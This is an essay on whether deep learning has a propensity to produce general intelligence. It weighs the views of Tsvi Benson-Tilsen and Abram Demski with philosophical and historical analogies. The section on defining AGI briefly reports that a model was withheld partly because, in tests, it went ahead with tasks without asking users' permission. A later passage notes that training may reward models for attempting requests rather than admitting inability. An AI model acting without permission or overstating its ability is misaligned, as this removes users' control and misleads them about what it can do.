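# Does deep learning have a propensity to produce general intelligence? The seed argument and its critics

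## What the seed argument claims

Deep learning is the method behind nearly all of today's prominent artificial intelligence, from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to programs that play Go better than any person. Engineers build a large network of simple numerical parts, show it examples, and let a training procedure adjust it until its errors become small, rather than writing out the rules it should follow. People in the field disagree about how far this can go. Some think it can produce general intelligence (AGI), the ability to learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Some expect it to go on to superintelligence, intelligence far beyond the best humans in nearly every field.

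According to the seed argument, deep learning already has the capacity to produce general intelligence and needs only the right conditions, much as an acorn can become an oak if it has soil, water and light. Today's systems fall short of general intelligence, but on this view that doesn't show they lack the capacity, just as an acorn's lack of a trunk doesn't show that it can't become a tree. Critics answer that botanists know what in an acorn makes it grow into an oak, but nobody has found the equivalent in deep learning.

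An acorn has what a philosopher would call a propensity, a real tendency to produce a certain result in suitable conditions. The tendency exists even when the result is absent. The analogy separates the cause that carries the capacity (the seed) from the conditions that let the capacity develop (soil, water, warmth). More of the conditions cannot make up for a missing cause, so watering a pebble will never produce a tree.

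The "seed" is the continuing deep learning research programme, rather than any one product. It includes the programme's methods, people and money, and the ideas researchers are likely to add.

### How deep learning works

A unit, the smallest part of a network, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds the products and one more adjustable number, b, and passes the total through a simple function f, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, it computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b). Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next. A network is "deep" if it has several layers between the first input and the final output.

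In *Deep Learning*, Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the field, explains training with the example of handwritten digits. The inputs are images, each labelled with the digit it shows. The weights start as random numbers, so the network's first guesses are worthless. A formula measures the error E, the gap between the network's output and the label. An algorithm called back-propagation then works backwards through the layers to find how E would change if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step to reduce the error. The new w equals the old w minus η · ∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. After very many repetitions, the network has learned a mapping from images to digits. Marcus grants that deep networks are remarkably good at learning such mappings. Nothing in the procedure is specific to digits, which is a large part of its appeal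 to people who hope for generality.

Large language models (LLMs) are trained on text by the same procedure. In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). The error is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. The text supplies the labels, so nobody has to write them and the training data can include much of the internet.

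Developers then add reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate with Tsvi about the prospects of AGI, Abram describes two kinds. In the first, a second model learns from human judges to tell better answers from worse, and developers use its scores to train the LLM. In the second, the tasks have answers that a computer can check. The model writes out long reasoning for each task, and the developers keep the attempts that reach a correct answer and train the model to reason that way more generally. Neither kind changes the basic system of layers, weights and small corrections.

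### What would count as the oak

Whether the seed argument is true depends heavily on what counts as general intelligence. In September 2026 OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on about this time as the moment when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said outright that "AGI has arrived". If they are right, AGI already exists and there is little left to argue about. But neither man gave a definition, test or threshold for AGI, a gap that AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) highlights, and no generally accepted test exists.

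On the loosest definition of general intelligence, deep learning produced it years ago. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser distinguishes how general a system is from how good it is, which people often confuse. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were barely articulate but could be asked almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considered that generality enough to say that AGI arrived with language models. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who first made AGI a goal, has a much stricter standard. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read much less than today's models and would learn and reason better.

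OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) points out that this definition requires both valuable work and autonomy, and that a system can meet the first requirement without the second. In late September OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because in tests it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. In Infobae's reading, people who say AI has reached human level usually mean that it does well-specified tasks under supervision, while people who deny it usually mean that it can't yet be left unsupervised. The two groups can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it has reached human level.

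Researchers who prefer a measurable definition borrow from intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both were much stronger on knowledge than on storing long-term memories. These models are now old, but the finding of a jagged profile remains relevant because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) stresses, excellence in one domain does not make up for failure in another under this kind of definition.

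Even with the domains fixed, someone has to choose how well a system must perform to count as "human-level". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing systems with a sample of people on ten faculties. The threshold could be above the median on all ten, which means matching at least half the sample on each, or the 99th percentile on all ten, which hardly any person reaches.

Other definitions focus on learning. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competences in any domain, given enough time and information. This definition draws on François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than by the skills it already has. Chollet traces the idea of a machine that learns as a child does to Alan Turing's 1950 paper, which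 proposed building a simple machine that can learn and then educating it. Turing's child machine is probably the closest early parallel to the seed image. Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook. Chollet thinks that both this blank-slate picture and the opposite view, that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs, are probably wrong.

"Superintelligence" has the same problem. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", although Infobae notes that the new term has the same legal scope as the old one for now. *For the Record* (2023), a short anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, sets a much higher standard, reserving the word for an entity whose achievements would immediately end all debate, such as building a shell of solar collectors around a star.

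The seed argument needs a target between these extremes. If a 2020 chatbot meets the target, the argument is true but uninteresting. A suitable target is the ability to learn and do roughly the full range of things people can. Achieving it would be significant, but it doesn't require feats such as enclosing a star.

### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Deep learning, taken as a research track, has the propensity to produce general intelligence.
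2. The conditions still missing are of known kinds: computing power, data, engineering and money.
3. People will supply those conditions.
4. So deep learning will produce general intelligence.

The first premise concerns the cause and the next two concern the conditions. A person can accept the first and still reject the conclusion, because "has what it takes" is a weaker claim than "will probably do it". Acorns have what it takes to become oaks, but most never do. If the propensity is only probabilistic, the conclusion must be too. Someone who gives 80% to the first premise, 80% to the second if the first holds, and 80% to the third if both hold can infer only about a 51% chance of general intelligence by this route. The argument also gives no date, so forecasters who expect AGI by 2030 are adding a claim about speed.

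Critics attack the seed argument at different points. The most thorough reject the first premise for deep learning as a whole. *The AI Race*, a 2024 paper by Jérémie Sublime, covers three families of modern AI, all based on deep neural networks, and concludes that such networks are poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations. *Future of AI*, a chapter in the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, argues that these models are large curves fitted to large amounts of data and struggle to adapt to novelty. A blogger who had stopped believing in AI catastrophe argued similarly about LLMs, and readers replied that strong enough reinforcement learning would select for creativity and agency, as evolution did. He answered in *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* that showing something is "not fundamentally impossible" gives no reason to expect it. This is a fair reply to anyone who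 argues only from possibility, but not to a proponent who has positive evidence.

Tsvi's position is milder and, I think it is fair to say of the exchange, harder to dislodge.

He claims that the performance of current systems is not very strong evidence that they have "the makings of a strong mind", a phrase close to the language of seeds. He does not claim that deep learning lacks a propensity to produce general intelligence.

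Tsvi also rejects the second premise. He argues that making a strong mind takes many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an immensely long and rich search, and that people have found few so far. If he is right, part of the seed is missing, and no amount of computing power can replace it. *A Bear Case*, a 2025 forum post, rejects the premise more directly, claiming that none of the known avenues of progress is enough for AGI. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists what is lacking (hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation, reliability) and adds that LLMs have made no progress on any of it. Later results undercut that last claim. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that drops a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves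 its reasoning between steps, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person, according to the AGI Society. The test's organisers warn that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

The third premise has drawn less criticism. *How I hope the EA community will respond* argues that developers cannot feasibly scale up reinforcement learning enough to gain even one more jump of the size that used to separate GPT generations. Tsvi raises the related worry that progress could stall somewhere within the human range for lack of better training data, since people write most of what the models learn from.

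### Four readings of the first premise

The first premise does not specify how much the seed contains. It can be read in at least four ways, each of which would be true under different conditions.

| Reading | Claim | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Present methods suffice, given more computing power and data | A larger system of today's kind reaches general intelligence | Some essential ability stops improving while computing power and data keep growing |
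| Extension | Deep learning suffices once it adds further ideas of the kind it has produced before | General intelligence arrives in a trained network after new architectures or training methods | The missing ability needs a mechanism that training a network cannot yield |
| Component | Deep learning will be one part of a general intelligence whose other parts come from elsewhere | The first general intelligence joins trained networks to something of another kind | Networks suffice alone, or the first general intelligence contains none |
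| Successor | Deep learning systems will do the research that finds whatever method does suffice | Such systems discover the method | People find it without them, or nobody finds it |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the scale reading its best-known wording in *The Intelligence Age*: "Deep learning worked, got predictably better with scale". On this reading the second premise is literally true, since the only remaining work is to buy and build what scaling requires, but this reading is also the most open to refutation.

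Many people inside the laboratories hold something closer to the extension reading. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI around 2028 or 2029 but says continual learning, memory and reasoning are still unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a return to "the age of research, just with big computers", as quoted by the newsletter writer Wegner. Abram defends this reading by pointing to past progress. Pretraining alone was limited to roughly what people can write in bulk. Human feedback raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. Checkable tasks raised it again, because the training data no longer had to come from people. The method has therefore changed twice in about four years, and he sees no reason why a third change should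 not follow.

An idea nobody has had yet is a poor match for soil or water, because a gardener knows what water is and where to get it. If the proponent counts future ideas among the conditions, the second premise fails, because those ideas are not of a known kind. If the proponent counts them as part of the seed, the first premise becomes a prediction about what researchers will discover, and it needs its own support. Most of the dispute between Abram and Tsvi is over this point.

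The component and extension readings differ on where the new parts come from. One example is the ability to manipulate symbols, as in algebra or logic. *The probability that artificial general intelligence will be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes critics who want to impose a classical symbolic system on top of deep learning, and advocates who expect gradient descent to learn one like any other function. Both sides agree that the ability is necessary. If the critics are right, deep learning is only one component of general intelligence, something like a tree's root system, and the acorn image overstates its role.

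Abram also relies on the successor reading. He says LLMs may keep some basic limitations and still become good enough at research to take over the search for remedies, in a field where it is easy to try again after a failure. The seed metaphor fits this reading poorly, because the deep learning system is now the gardener who finds the acorn rather than the acorn itself. Human brains have a propensity to produce general AI in the same indirect sense. But the indirect route matters as much as the direct one for predicting where the research will lead.

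### Where deep learning stops

Much public scepticism is about LLMs, but people often cite it as if it were about deep learning in general. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, considers LLMs a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up AMI. In a September 2026 lecture at Sciences Po in Paris, he said that LLMs are not a viable path to human-like intelligence and presented his own architecture, JEPA, which builds an internal representation of its surroundings instead of predicting the next word, as an LLM does (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). JEPA is also a deep neural network, so although LeCun rejects the scale reading as applied to LLMs, his project will confirm the extension reading if it succeeds.

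*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, offers a useful way to sort such views. It arranges the discoveries behind modern chatbots as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer network in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer (the design that LLMs use) in 2017, then human feedback and long written-out reasoning. The question for a sceptic is how far back the path to AGI branches off. LeCun puts the branch near the transformer. Marcus puts it earlier and expects a combination of deep learning and something else, which is the component reading. *The AI Race* puts it earlier still.

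Saying where a fork occurs requires a boundary around deep learning, and *For the Record*, whose full title ends in "DL ∩ ASI = ∅" (no superintelligence will be a deep learning system), draws an unusually clear one. Its rule of thumb is that an architecture is deep learning if it has a very large number of randomly initialised parameters, at least in the millions, in largely uniform layers, and a simple algorithm such as back-propagation updates them. By this rule, JEPA is deep learning and a hand-written logic program is not. Without some such boundary, the first premise cannot be false. One commenter on the post held that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning, because all of them must adjust large networks of interactions. That definition protects the seed argument, but the argument is then no longer about the existing research track.

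The post then makes two predictions. The weak thesis is that deep learning will not be enough to create a superintelligence. The post extends this to future architectures within the boundary, so the thesis contradicts both the scale and extension readings. The strong thesis is that the first superintelligence will not use deep learning even as a component. A superintelligence that used a few network layers to process images would refute it, but one running on a chip that deep learning systems helped to design would not. Both theses concern only superintelligence, so a person could accept them and still expect deep learning to reach the human level.

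Despite the names, the strong thesis does not entail the weak one. The strong thesis is about what deep learning has the capacity to do, and the weak thesis is about which method produces superintelligence first. If researchers built a superintelligence by some other method in a world where deep learning would have got there ten years later, the strong thesis would be true and the weak thesis false.

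Commenters at the time were mostly unpersuaded. One gave the strong thesis less than a 15% chance of being true and said his view of the weak one depended on details such as how much other machinery the system may contain and whether it must be a single network. Another thought the key question was whether an AI built by machine learning could itself build a successor superintelligence, a possibility compatible with both theses.

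## What it takes to show an unrealised propensity

On every reading, the first premise implies that deep learning has a capacity it has not yet fully exercised. Philosophers have asked for more than two thousand years how anyone could know that something has such a capacity, and seeds were among their first examples.

### Seeds and their conditions

Aristotle, in *Metaphysics*, sets a stricter standard than most people who use the seed metaphor today. He argues that earth is not potentially a man, and that even human seed is not potentially one until it has entered something else and changed there. It becomes potentially a man only when it reaches a state from which it will develop on its own unless something outside prevents it. He has another test for things that people make. Materials are potentially a house if nothing in them prevents it and the builder need not add, remove or change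 anything first. Earth is not potentially a statue, since it must turn into bronze before a sculptor can use it.

Engineers make neural networks, so the test for houses fits deep learning better than the test for living things. On the scale reading, deep learning passes, because it needs only more chips and data, much as a house needs more bricks. On the extension reading, it fails, because someone must still add new kinds of ideas. Today's methods would then be a start towards general intelligence, roughly as earth is a start for a sculptor who must still find out how to make the bronze for a statue.

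Buddhist writers drew the distinction between cause and conditions on which the seed argument depends. In 84000's *The Rice Seedling* (2018), an English translation of a scripture that had reached China by the early fifth century, the bodhisattva Maitreya explains how a plant grows. The seed is the cause, and without it there is no sprout. The seed also needs six conditions to form a sprout: earth supports it, water moistens it, fire ripens it, wind opens it, space leaves it unobstructed and the season transforms it. Maitreya adds that a small seed can yield a large fruit, and that the type of seed determines the type of fruit.

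The seed's small size helps the proponent, since it means that an early system's modest abilities are no objection. The point about types is less helpful, because a farmer who can't tell rice from weeds doesn't know what the field will produce. Maitreya can also say what each condition does to the seed. Proponents of the seed argument can say that computing power and data reduce a network's error, but they can't yet say which condition supplies, for example, the ability to form new concepts.

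### Popper's propensities

Aristotle and Maitreya could rely on countless past harvests. The first general intelligence will arrive only once, if at all, so nobody can estimate its probability from how often it has happened. In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed an account of probability that covers single events. He called probabilities propensities, a word that already had a botanical use. *Propensity representations of probability*, by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, cites a writer of 1660 who asked why certain plants have a propensity to send forth roots. For Popper, p(a, b) = r means that conditions b have a tendency of strength r to produce result a. The probability belongs to the conditions, so it exists even if they occur only once.

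On Popper's account, the propensity for general intelligence belongs to the whole arrangement of methods, researchers, chips and money, which is a good reason to treat the research track as the seed. But we can't estimate this propensity through repeated trials, as we could with a die, because we can't rerun the 2020s. *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability* explains that the account also has a circularity problem. Nobody can specify what kind of disposition a propensity is without mentioning probabilities, so propensities can't explain what probabilities are. The seed argument survives this objection because it doesn't need a definition of probability. Even so, saying that deep learning has a 70% propensity for general intelligence adds nothing to saying that general intelligence is 70% likely, unless the speaker can identify what in the arrangement fixes the number.

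### Masks, mimics and finks

Philosophers now discuss these questions as questions about dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. The simplest analysis, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is that a thing has a disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. On this analysis, a fragile glass is one that would break if someone struck it. The analysis has several well-known counterexamples, and each has a close parallel in the debate over deep learning.

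A glass packed in soft material will survive a blow although it is as fragile as ever. Philosophers call the packing a mask. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter, which suggests that the standard software was masking an ability the model already had. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability until someone has checked whether something is masking it.

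The opposite mistake is to credit something with a propensity it lacks. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish within earshot of a man who hates styrofoam and tears up any piece he hears. The man will tear the dish to pieces if someone strikes it, even though it isn't fragile. Critics think many successes of large language models are mimicry of this kind. In their view, the model produces the sentences an expert would produce, but the expertise belongs to the people who wrote the training text.

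The third counterexample involves a dead electrical wire attached to a device called a fink, which senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it live. The wire would therefore conduct electricity if touched, even though it is dead. The extension reading has the same structure, with present methods as the wire and the research community as the device, supplying a missing idea whenever progress stalls. Some philosophers reply that a wire in that setting is live. Lewis held that a thing's dispositions depend only on its internal properties, so on his view the wire is dead whatever is attached to it.

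Which evidence is relevant depends on whether the propensity belongs to the research track or to the present method. The record of researchers' inventiveness counts in favour of a propensity in the research track, but only the behaviour of the networks is evidence about whether the present method has one.

Lewis repaired the analysis by requiring an internal property B which, together with the circumstances, would cause the result. For the live wire, B is its free electrons. Under his definition B must exist, but nobody has to know what it is. A propensity can therefore be real but unexplained, which is the only kind that a proponent of the seed argument can claim at present.

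Molière mocked such claims in 1673 with a student doctor who explains that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. Saying that deep learning will produce general intelligence because it has a propensity to do so explains just as little. But the student's answer is true, and it does tell us something. It places the cause in the drug rather than in the patient's expectations, and it predicts that the next patient will fall asleep too. Doctors knew that opium causes sleep long before chemists isolated morphine in the nineteenth century, because they had watched it work on many patients.

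### Three grounds for ascribing a propensity

There can be good grounds for ascribing an unrealised propensity to a thing without a full explanation. Earlier things of its kind may have developed that way, someone may understand the mechanism well enough to predict the result, or the thing may already have partly developed. Tsvi accepts much the same list in his debate with Abram. He would be confident if someone had already built a general intelligence, could do the engineering and mathematics that show a design will work, or had a proof of concept for the core elements.

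An acorn meets all three criteria. Oaks have grown from acorns before, botanists understand how, and anyone can dig up an acorn that has put out a root.

Deep learning has no track record of this sort, unless one agrees with Huang that AGI has already arrived. A proponent can look for a precedent in a wider kind that includes deep learning. The human brain would be a fully developed example if it resembles an artificial network closely enough. But earlier approaches to AI also belong to such a kind, and several of them began well and then stalled. This pattern led critics to speak of a "first-step fallacy", the mistake of treating an early success as the start of a continuous path to the goal. Whether the track record supports the proponent therefore depends on which kind is used for the comparison.

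The mechanism is only partly understood. Engineers know exactly how gradient descent changes each weight, but nobody can work out from this which abilities will appear in a large network. Nobody has a list of the parts of a general intelligence to check the network against, either.

The proponent's best evidence for an unrealised propensity is partial development. Deep learning systems hold conversations, write software and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. A root on an acorn is evidence of a future oak because people know that seedlings grow into trees. Someone who had never seen a tree might mistake the seedling for a kind of grass. Similarly, the abilities of today's systems support the seed argument only if there is reason to believe that these systems are an early stage in the development of a general intelligence, which Tsvi disputes.

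### The case that nobody knows the cause

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen set out much of his case two years before the debate in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023). In the debate he adds that a piece of silicon doesn't contain the necessary algorithmic ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Without strong evidence that people already have all or most of those ideas, nobody can justifiably be confident that general intelligence is a few years away, and a forecast should spread its probability over a long period.

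His own estimates, which he calls rough, follow this pattern. In 2023 he put the chance of AGI arriving within about 10 to 15 years at 3–10%, and the chance of it arriving in the 45 years after that at another 40–45%, with a median of around 2075. In 2025 he put the chance that the laboratories' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%. He does not deny that general AI is possible, or even that it is likely eventually.

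Much of the 2023 post discusses why other people feel more confident than this. Some reason that the old obstacles have gone, so nothing now prevents current systems from becoming AGI. Tsvi answers that a bridge doesn't hold weight merely because nothing stops it, and that somebody has to arrange the steel so that it does. The same is true of plants on Maitreya's list, where only one of the six conditions, space, is the absence of an obstacle.

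Others say "we just need X", where X might be memory, continual learning or self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself. Tsvi replies that most examples of X are much weaker than the X that people imagine. Self-play, for example, provides endless data of increasing difficulty, and AlphaZero used it to master chess and Go. Evolution and children also rely on a kind of self-play, but theirs is far richer than a program's games against itself. A laboratory can therefore announce that it has solved "memory" and still lack whatever human memory contributes to intelligence. This applies to any short list of remaining problems, including Hassabis's.

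The most distinctive part of Tsvi's case is his account of where concepts come from. He calls an idea originary if the thinker formed it rather than copied it, so an old idea that someone reinvents independently is still originary. He argues that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word "chair" to that concept. A language model starts from sentences written by people who already had the concept. According to the TsviBT post, the model acquires fixed, partial concepts, which it can combine in new ways but can't rework to fit an unfamiliar context as a person would.

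Tsvi thinks this breaks an inference that is reliable for people. If a person makes certain remarks about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can conclude that she could recognise the same structures elsewhere and predict what would happen if someone altered them. The same remarks from a language model don't support that conclusion. When a model does something impressive, Tsvi wants observers to conclude both that the model is more general than they expected and that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. He calls the second conclusion "the missing update".

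A proponent might answer that the core procedures of thought are somewhere in the training text. Tsvi doubts it, because mathematicians publish a tidied result and leave out the false starts, the half-formed ideas and the small judgements used to reject them. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, wrote about how they thought, but even they could describe only a little of it.

He also compares the pressures that shape brains and networks. Evolution selects whole organisms, so it can favour a small genetic change whose benefit builds up over twenty years of learning. Training mostly rewards performance on short tasks with clear scores. Tsvi therefore expects human AI research to make the easiest gains and to yield systems with an odd balance of abilities. His view predicts great success on short, checkable tasks and much slower progress elsewhere.

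Progress may still continue, but Tsvi says this tells us little about what any fixed set of ideas can achieve. Someone who saw carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight might have predicted a horse-drawn carriage that could haul a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but they did so by using engines instead of horses.

### Abram's answer

Abram Demski accepts that general intelligence needs several ideas and that silicon doesn't contain them by default, but he denies that this makes general intelligence a long way off. He replies that the same reasoning would show that any bridge is a long way off, and that bridges become much more likely once people are trying to build them. He also expects the missing ideas to be easier than Tsvi does, partly because so much progress has come from simply scaling up.

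Abram grants that the models of 2025 had the weaknesses Tsvi describes. A model could explain textbook category theory to him without a mistake and then blunder when he asked for a slightly unfamiliar application. But he sees several ordinary explanations. Training may reward a model for trying to satisfy a request when it should admit that it can't. The model may be too small, since larger models generally learn more from the same data, or it may need a different training regime. He cites the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much text as a person encounters. Some of these models have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Tsvi objects that GPT-2 is far less capable than current models. Abram answers that the challenge had small budgets, and that his own earlier view, that such networks inherently use data too inefficiently, would have ruled out even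 this result.

They also disagree about a study by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and found the models could sometimes write out its code. Abram sees this as a small amount of real concept learning. Tsvi thinks the models already had the relevant concept and only learned what the new label referred to. Both readings fit the result, as far as their exchange shows. Abram worries that a critic can always redefine creativity as whatever machines can't yet do, as people once credited God with whatever science had not explained.

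His second defence doesn't require machines to be creative. He thinks AI research has had many more ideas than people to try them out, and that a professor's plan might take generations of graduate students thirty years to carry out. If AI reduced that work to weeks, human researchers could test every neglected idea and quickly learn from the results. Tsvi agrees that AI will speed up such work but doubts that it will more than double the pace of the research that matters. He thinks deep ideas take long struggle, and that having ten times the free time doesn't make them come ten times faster.

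Abram thinks the dispute depends on whether the networks that laboratories will soon be able to train can implement the essential ingredients of intelligence, and whether the available data will select for them. He believes the answer to each is yes. Both conditions have to hold, because a network could be large enough to contain a suitable circuit that training never finds.

The debate lowered his estimate of the chance of superintelligence by about 2030 from 50% or 60% to about 30%. He reasoned that laboratories had been finding a major new training method only about once every two years, and that spending on computing could not keep growing so fast for much longer. One or two more methods, or scale alone, would therefore have to be enough for superintelligence by then. Tsvi still thought 30% was too high, because he had seen no proof of concept for the core elements.

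### A propensity that someone did show in advance

A claim about something nobody has ever seen can be well grounded. In September 1933, before anyone had seen a nuclear chain reaction, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that one would be possible if some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed and someone gathered enough of it in one place. If each reaction sets off k more on average, then after n rounds there are kⁿ times as many reactions as at the start, so the process dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. With k = 2, eighty rounds multiply the number of reactions by about 10²⁴.

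Szilard knew the exact condition but not which element met it. He searched for years, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that there was no longer any need to maintain the patent. That month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Early in 1939 teams in New York and Paris, including Szilard's, found that each split atom released about two or more neutrons. The first controlled chain reaction followed in December 1942.

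So a track record isn't essential. By the spring of 1939 physicists had good reason to ascribe the propensity to uranium, because they had a theory that specified the requirements and a measurement showing that uranium met the main one. Engineering problems remained, above all that uranium itself absorbs many of the neutrons, but these concerned the conditions for realising the propensity.

Deep learning is closer to where the nuclear chain reaction was in 1933, and in one respect it is behind, because Szilard could have written down what he was looking for. Nobody can name a quantity that would guarantee general intelligence once it passed a certain value. The closest equivalent to k comes from the successor reading. It is the number of further advances of the same size that each advance in AI helps to bring about. If that number were above 1, progress would feed on itself. Researchers can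 try to measure it, but a value above 1 today would not show how long it would stay there or where the process would end.

The comparison also counts against the critics, because Szilard's failure to identify the element he needed was poor evidence that it didn't exist. Physicists had been firing neutrons at uranium since 1934 without realising they were splitting it, so the element was already in their laboratories when he gave up on his patent.

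### Ignorance on both sides

The main reply to the critics is that we can't know deep learning lacks what general intelligence requires if we don't know what those requirements are. This reply works well against critics who are confident that the propensity is absent, since they too need to explain the mechanism.

*Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (Elton, 2020) argues that some extrapolation will always be beyond deep learning, because it mostly interpolates between its training examples. Elton takes from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that good explanations are hard to vary. The Greek myth that the goddess Demeter's sadness causes the seasons is a bad explanation because any other god would do as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is a good one because the geometry leaves little room for change. Elton argues that such explanations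 let science predict things nobody has observed. He is more specific than Tsvi about what deep learning lacks, which is the ability to form good explanations.

But Elton concedes that nobody had formalised what makes an explanation hard to vary, so there is no way to prove that a network can't find such an explanation. Some of his evidence is also out of date. He wrote that AI systems could perform only the exact tasks they had been trained on, and cited a program that failed at the video game Breakout when the paddle was moved 3% higher. General-purpose chatbots have since disproved the broad claim, though the brittleness he described was real.

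Tsvi's position is harder to answer in this way because he claims only ignorance. The usual response is that people have often succeeded without understanding. Farmers bred better crops for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made this point about animal breeding. Tsvi replies that breeders choose among animals that evolution has already refined, whereas deep learning begins with random weights. He adds that he would expect AGI much sooner if researchers were instead altering and recombining detailed copies of human brains.

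Farmers also had a track record, since they had seen what last year's seeds became. Their success shows that one can attribute a propensity without knowing the mechanism, but not without any grounds at all. The proponent's best response is that a network has more to work with than its random weights. Training on human text gives it something like the breeder's stock, because the text contains a great deal of thought that people have already refined. Abram and Tsvi disagree about whether it contains enough.

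Someone who doesn't know whether deep learning can lead to general intelligence has no reason to rule it out, and should give it a substantial probability. Predicting that it will happen by 2030 requires separate support. Tsvi's argument is strongest against confident dates, and Abram's drop from 50% to 30% was also about dates.

### A toy calculation

Evidence can change the probabilities of hypotheses even when nobody understands the mechanism. Under Bayes' rule, the new probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability times its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, divided by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses.

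Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives the scale reading a prior of 0.3, the extension reading 0.5, and neither of them 0.2. "Neither" covers the component and successor readings as well as outright failure. Deep learning then has a striking success, which this person judges had a probability of 0.6 under the scale reading, 0.3 under the extension reading, and 0.05 under neither. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.18, 0.15 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.34, gives updated probabilities of about 0.53, 0.44 and 0.03, so the success has reduced the probability of "neither" from one in five to one in 34.

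Nearly all of that change comes from the 0.05 figure, which Tsvi would reject. He thinks training aims directly at short tasks with clear scores, so he would expect striking successes on them even if essential ideas are missing. The table shows the results for likelihoods closer to his, and for a more sceptical starting point.

| Prior (scale, extension, neither) | Likelihood of the success | Result (scale, extension, neither) |
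|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.53, 0.44, 0.03 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.35, 0.49, 0.16 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.33, 0.50, 0.17 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 |

If a sceptic accepts the first set of likelihoods, a single success lowers their credence from 0.6 to 0.17. With the second set, the same sceptic's credence hardly changes. The two sides can therefore see the same demonstration, reason correctly and still disagree widely.

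A long run of successes is weaker evidence if the successes share a source. Applying the first set of likelihoods twice would cut the probability of "neither" from 0.2 to about 0.003, but that treats the two successes as independent. If both came from the same source, such as a large store of human solutions to similar problems, the second was likely once the first had happened and adds little evidence. The rule also applies to failures. Someone who gave a success a probability of 0.6 on the scale reading gave its absence 0.4, and must lower their probability for the scale reading if the success doesn't come.

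The most useful evidence would be a success that is improbable unless deep learning has a propensity to produce general intelligence. Abram asked Tsvi for a benchmark that would capture his claim about analogies. Tsvi was reluctant because benchmarks almost always consist of the short, clearly scored tasks he considers uninformative. Taken too far, this objection would protect his view from any result. But he listed three things that language models probably would not do in the next few years: produce many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, and match current performance with 300 times less training data. He later thought the last figure should have been 1,000 or 3,000.

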